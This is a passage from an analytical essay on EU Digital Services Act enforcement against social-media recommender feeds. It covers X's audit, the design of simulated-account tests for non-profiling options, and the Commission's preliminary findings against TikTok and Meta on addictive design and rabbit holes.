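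Two other findings in BDO's report are hard to accept. BDO accepted hashtags that users type themselves, such as #ad, as both the way to declare a commercial post and the label that Article 26(2) requires. It also wrote that X withholds ads unsuitable for families from users under 18, which suggests that they see other ads, but in the next passage it wrote that they see no ads at all.

BDO gave a negative overall opinion because it had not tested ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, including those on dark patterns, systemic risks and the ad archive. It said that the opinion would otherwise have been positive with comments. BDO argued that it could not design proper tests without documents explaining the Commission's suspicions. This is a weak reason, because the delegated regulation requires more testing where an auditor has reasonable doubts, and a formal investigation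 is a good reason to have them. FTI had reached conclusions on matters that were under investigation. In December 2025, the Commission fined X partly over the ad archive, which BDO had not tested.

On the same timetable, the third round of reports was due around the end of November 2026. The first reports on ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox will come later, because their first audited period starts when the strictest duties begin to apply to them, at the end of December. Their auditors have until the end of 2027 to finish, and the public may not see the reports until March 2028.

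### Testing with simulated accounts

Solarova and colleagues recommend adding "algorithmic auditing" to the existing audits. Researchers choose a question, design user profiles and have software or people act them out. They then record what the platform shows each account and compare the results. Because they observe what the platform would show users, they don't have to rely on its documents. The method cannot replace the rest of the audit, since researchers cannot use simulated accounts to check things like a platform's security practices.

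Solarova and colleagues' worked example concerns ads shown to minors. One group of accounts has ages from 14 to 17 and the other from 18 to 25, and both groups have the same mix of interests, such as gaming and fitness. Each account builds up a viewing history and then uses the app for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The researchers count the ads that match its interests. If the minors do not see significantly fewer of these ads than the adults, the researchers would conclude that the platform is profiling the minors.

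That conclusion does not follow, because with only a few accounts in each group, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance, and a platform that obeys the law would then fail the test. An ad for running shoes next to a fitness video may also be contextual, which is legal. A better test would compare minors with a history of watching fitness videos to minors with a history of watching gaming videos. Both groups would then watch the same neutral videos while the researchers record the ads. If the fitness group gets more fitness ads, the platform is probably using their histories.

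The same design works for Article 26(3), with adult accounts that differ only in whether they have watched videos about depression. For Article 27, the TikTok experiment by Kaplan and colleagues has already tested a platform's description in a similar way.

### Two accounts with opposite histories

For Article 38, Solarova and colleagues suggest observing whether choosing the non-profiling option changes anything. A change alone proves little, because the new feed could still rely on profiling. A small test of an imaginary video app could go further:

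1. Researchers open four accounts with the same age, country, language and type of phone. None of them follows anyone.
2. For two weeks, with personalisation on, account A watches only cooking and account B only football. Accounts C and D both watch only cooking.
3. Each pair opens the app at the same moment, and the researchers record the first 100 videos in each feed. The accounts scroll at the same speed without reacting to anything.
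4. All four accounts switch to the non-profiling option, and the researchers repeat the recording.
5. The researchers count how many videos the two accounts in each pair have in common.

The results might look like this:

| Pair | Shared videos, personalisation on | Shared videos, non-profiling option on |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite histories (A and B) | 5 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Same history (C and D) | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

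With personalisation on, opposite viewing histories greatly reduce the overlap, so the test can detect their effect. With personalisation off, the overlap is almost the same for both pairs, which suggests that the app no longer uses viewing history to choose videos. If A and B had shared only 50 videos while C and D shared 80, viewing history would still be affecting the feed. Researchers would need many such pairs to tell a small gap from chance.

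The test needs C and D, the pair with the same history. Suppose the option shows each account 100 videos, drawn separately at random from the 1,000 most popular. Any two accounts would then share only about ten, and somebody who tested only A and B could mistake this for strong personalisation. C and D would also share about ten, which shows that history is not the cause.

Even a clear gap between the pairs does not prove profiling. If the app leaves out videos that a person has already watched, A will miss some popular cooking videos and B some popular football videos. That lowers their overlap even if the app predicts nothing about either of them. The researchers could check whether the missing videos are ones that each account had already watched.

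A result with no gap is also limited. The accounts have the same age and country, so the test would not detect profiling based on those. The accounts only scroll, so the test would miss a feed that adapts to the last ten minutes of clicks, unless the researchers add a run in which A finishes the videos that B skips. The test would also miss a trust score for authors, because it would affect both feeds equally. A result for the home feed does not apply to comments or search, which need their own tests.

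Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. The platform may recognise them, and two weeks of viewing only cooking content is very different from years of ordinary use. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that such studies need separate software for each platform and have proved hard to replicate. Platforms also change quickly. TikTok's inaccurate explanations for individual videos had disappeared by the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their paper.

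Finally, the test shows only what reaches the feed. The app could keep profiling A while the option is on and save the results for later, which it should not do under the EDPB's guidelines. Detecting this requires access to the platform's systems, which auditors have. Their tests may also include experiments under the delegated regulation, so an auditor could already run simulated accounts and trace what the platform does with the accounts' data.

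## Commission enforcement against personalised feeds

Even a non-profiling option that passes every test can leave the feed unchanged for people who never choose it. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own systems, including the profiled feeds these people keep. In 2026 the Commission called for changes to the feeds of TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. Its findings are all still preliminary, so they do not yet oblige TikTok or Meta to change anything.

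### Opting out and reducing risk

A platform complies with Article 38 by offering a recommender option not based on profiling, however few people use it. Article 34 also requires it to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service. As Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) explains, these risks include illegal content, harm to fundamental rights or elections, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The platform must consider how its recommender systems influence these risks, then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures under Article 35, which may include changing those systems.

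The non-profiling option can help only people who use it, though a platform might argue that it is itself such a measure. If a feed shows harmful amounts of diet content to 100,000 people and 3,000 of them turn personalisation off, the option has helped at most 3%. For the other 97,000, the platform needs a measure that works without their doing anything, which usually means changing the profiled feed.

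The duty also covers the feed without profiling. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, the chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources, and a platform offering such a feed would have to consider this in its assessment.

The opt-out is easier for an individual to use than Article 35. Marta can choose another feed today without proving that the profiled one harms her. If she thinks the platform has underestimated a risk, she depends largely on the Commission, because lawyers disagree about whether private parties can enforce Article 35 in court. Article 35 also requires measures to be "proportionate", so a platform can weigh the cost of a measure against the harm it prevents.

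### TikTok's addictive design

On 6 February 2026, the Commission issued its first preliminary findings on the design of a feed. It objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the constant supply of new videos puts users' brains into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive behaviour.

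The Commission accused TikTok of assessing this risk inadequately by disregarding how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also thought TikTok's protections were too weak, since users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls.

The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll "over time", introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. The summary does not explain how TikTok should adapt the recommender system, and "over time" could mean gradually or after a period of use.

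According to Verfassungsblog, TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform and promised to challenge them by every available means. The charge about night-time use should be fairly easy to settle, because it depends on whether TikTok took the figures into account. Proving that the design causes compulsive use is harder. The Commission relied on internal data, scientific studies and expert interviews, but it had not published the full findings a month later, so outsiders could not judge the evidence.

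### Instagram and Facebook

On 10 July 2026 the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Meta. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) names the same four features. Meta allegedly disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimising formats such as Reels and Stories could lead to excessive use. The Commission found that people could easily dismiss Meta's time limits, including the ones teenagers get by default. It also considered tips on a separate "safety centre" page insufficient.

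The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Users who like autoplay could turn it back on, but the default matters because people who never open their settings would get the version without it. Under Article 38, by contrast, those users keep the profiled feed.

Meta rejected the findings. Its spokesperson pointed to Teen Accounts, introduced during the investigation, which let parents block Instagram at night and cap daily use at 15 minutes (Taha (2026), in *EU threatens Meta with hefty fine over 'addictive design'*). This only partly answers the Commission, because the Commission objects that such controls demand too much of parents, and its findings also cover adults. Meta would have a better defence if it could show that teenagers used Instagram less at night after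 it introduced the accounts.

Bits of Freedom's *Meta's addictive design* (2026) welcomes the Commission's call for a less engagement-driven algorithm as consistent with the organisation's own lawsuit. However, the Dutch court made it easier for people to leave the profiled feed, while the Commission wants to change the feed itself.

### TikTok's rabbit holes

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission examined the ranking itself more closely in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The document concerns "rabbit holes", in which a person interacts with one kind of video and gets more and more of it. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, for example.

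Investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Officials told journalists that such videos could look harmless individually but do damage through repetition (Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The Commission obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. The officials described the case as the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major social network's engagement-based recommendations.

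The Commission alleges that TikTok's risk assessment was inadequate and its safeguards are ineffective. According to the press release, which Bot Mutiny's blog post *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes in full, TikTok's measures to diversify the feed do not reduce repetition enough, and the "not interested" button may not change the feed because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over the user's request. Martin adds that, according to the Commission, refreshing the feed helps only briefly and the button stops working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment independently supports that last point, as unwanted topics returned once accounts stopped pressing the button.

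TikTok's own risk report for 2025 also gives the Commission some support. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok acknowledged the risk of repeated exposure, which it calls "Concentrated Content". But TikTok rated this risk only as part of a broad category that also includes extended use and social comparison, so readers cannot tell how serious it considers that risk on its own. It rated the category "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them.

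TikTok supported the lower rating partly with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Its main safeguard, "dispersion", spaces out similar videos that its rules allow. Isola objects that the removal figures cannot show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. The report also omits how much repetition TikTok tolerates.

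TikTok may have better evidence than it published. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg and recounted by Martin, TikTok kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive changes intended to prevent repeated exposure. If TikTok formed the group at random, it could compare how often people inside and outside it received runs of similar videos. That comparison would test the safeguard far more directly than a count of removals.

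The Commission suggests that TikTok:

- rely more on preferences that users state explicitly
- stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations
- make its controls easier to find and use
- test the algorithm regularly

TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). It also claimed to give users "direct and intuitive control", according to Bot Mutiny. The Commission has kept its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. TikTok can examine the investigation file, but for now the public cannot check how often the feed produced a harmful sequence.

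### Ranking without viewing time

A "not interested" button can affect a feed without changing what comes first. A hypothetical ranker scores each video by the share of it that a user, Marta, is likely to watch, giving a diet video 0.8 and a gardening video 0.4. Each tap on the button deducts 0.3 from diet videos. After one tap, the diet video still ranks first, by 0.5 to 0.4. After a second tap, it falls to 0.2 and the gardening video ranks first. But if the deductions expire after a week, diet videos return to the top, although Marta has never asked for them.

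If the platform ignored viewing time and let Marta's taps count until she changed her mind, she would keep seeing fewer diet videos. But people watch far more videos than they like, share or reject, so the platform would have less information and its recommendations might become less accurate, especially for people who rarely tap anything.

Dropping viewing time would also not prevent every rabbit hole. A teenager with an eating disorder may like and save videos about extreme dieting, and a ranker that relies on likes would show her more of them. The Commission lists liking among the actions that lead to repetition. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) adds that people sometimes like a video because they think its subject deserves attention, not because they want to see more of it. TikTok would therefore still need an effective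 limit on repetition.

Nor would the change turn the feed into a non-profiling option, because TikTok would still be predicting which videos Marta will like.

### The guidelines on minors

Much of the November remedy resembles the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on Article 28, which requires all but the smallest platforms accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The guidelines advise platforms to prioritise what minors explicitly choose or reject over signals such as viewing time. They also advise platforms to test and adapt their recommender systems regularly, prevent repeated exposure to content that could harm minors, such as videos promoting dieting or unrealistic beauty standards, and let minors reset their feed completely.

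The guidelines also cover features around the feed. According to Verfassungsblog, the Commission advises platforms to turn off autoplay and push notifications by default, send no notifications during sleeping hours, and avoid exposing minors to endless scrolling. The Commission encourages platforms to extend these measures to adults.

The guidelines do not bind platforms, although the Commission uses them to judge compliance with Article 28. They help only if the platform recognises that a user is a child. Lena, who gave a false birth date, might miss protections reserved for minors, but she would benefit from a ranking change that applied to everyone.

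Pingen reports that in February 2026 the Commission announced a review of the guidelines to strengthen the protection of minors from harmful content. In September it proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from choosing what to show children based only on engagement signals. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. Platforms might easily satisfy it, since one that weighted viewing time at 95% and chosen topics at 5% could claim to comply.

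### Provisional findings and an uncertain legal basis

The Commission does not appear to have made a final decision on any of these feeds by 5 December 2026. The new preliminary findings it issued against Meta two days earlier concern scam ads (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The commitments it accepted from Meta cover reports and complaints about content, not recommendations (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). A separate investigation into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram is still open.

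Final decisions may take a long time. Julian Morgan calculates in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that the Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings against X to a fine. At the same pace, it would decide on TikTok's addictive design in July 2027, on Meta's in December 2027 and on TikTok's rabbit holes in April 2028. Appeals could add years. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie notes that the Commission could order interim measures if users risk serious harm, but it has not done so against TikTok.

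Morgan doubts that a court would uphold the findings. Authorities may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for it to know what the law requires, and Articles 34 and 35 mention neither addictive design nor infinite scroll. The Commission could have issued guidelines on such risks under Article 35(3) but has not. Morgan therefore sees the findings mainly as a way to pressure the companies into offering changes. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the next step for Meta as either a redesign or a non-compliance decision, which fits that view.

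The objection has more force against the February and July findings than against the November ones. A company could fairly ask where the DSA requires it to stop people from scrolling, but Article 34 expressly requires platforms to consider their recommender systems, and Article 35 lists changes to those systems as a possible measure. TikTok had also identified repeated exposure as a risk in its own report, so it can hardly claim that the concern was unforeseeable. It could still argue that no rule required it to abandon viewing time. The Commission gives that as an example of a solution, and TikTok might comply by proving that another one works.

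### The neglect of Article 38

A week after the findings against Meta, The Good Lobby (2026) asked why the Commission prioritises Articles 34 and 35 while leaving other provisions, especially the right to a non-profiling option, "effectively dormant".

The Commission has taken some steps to enforce users' right to recommendations not based on profiling. It is examining Shein's non-profiling option, obtained a promise from AliExpress to let customers choose whether it personalises recommendations, and defended Article 38 of the DSA, which requires a non-profiling option, in court against Amazon. But more than three years after that duty began to apply, the Commission does not appear to have issued even preliminary findings under Article 38. A Dutch court, rather than the Commission, decided whether Meta's options were accessible enough. The DSA lets the Commission choose which cases to open,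 so the delay is not necessarily unlawful, but this discretion does not explain why it made the choices it did.

One possible explanation is pressure from the United States, whose government opposes EU rules that affect American technology companies. Fabbri thinks this pressure may have made the Commission cautious but does not consider it a sufficient explanation, since the Commission fined Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission has also fined X under the DSA and issued three sets of preliminary findings against Meta in 2026. Political pressure might explain why the Commission has moved more slowly against Instagram's rabbit holes than TikTok's, although it opened the TikTok case three months earlier. But it does not explain why the Commission would demand a redesign of Instagram and make no finding against Meta about a switch, which would be much cheaper to fix.

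The evidence that the Commission lacked technical knowledge is better. In August 2025 it invited bids for research on how people interact with recommender systems. Fabbri recounts that it wanted to learn "how often users interact with options to better control their recommendations", including the non-profiling option. Two years after the duty took effect, the Commission evidently did not know enough about how people used that option.

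This gap could explain the Commission's hesitation over difficult questions, such as whether a particular feed involves profiling. But Article 27(3) requires an accessible switch however many people use it, and the Amsterdam judge could assess Meta's switch by looking at the screens. The Commission has also been building its technical capacity. Officials told Martin they had spent two and a half years developing some of the world's most advanced investigative tools.

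Fabbri suggests a related motive. The Commission may prefer to criticise a feed and wait for the company's solution because, if it specified a compliant design, platforms could attack that design on technical grounds. Its July demand for a "less engagement-oriented" system fits this theory, but by November it had named viewing time as a signal that TikTok should stop using.

The Commission may also have decided to deal with larger harms first. It does not appear to have said so publicly, and the only evidence is the pattern of its cases, which concern children, mental health, illegal products and fraud. That priority would be defensible, since a safer default feed could protect many millions of people who would never look for another one. But an Article 38 case could be much simpler than an investigation involving 20,000 videos and a team of psychiatrists. It could also bring quicker relief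 to people who already want to leave a harmful feed, since a final decision on TikTok's rabbit holes may not come until 2028.
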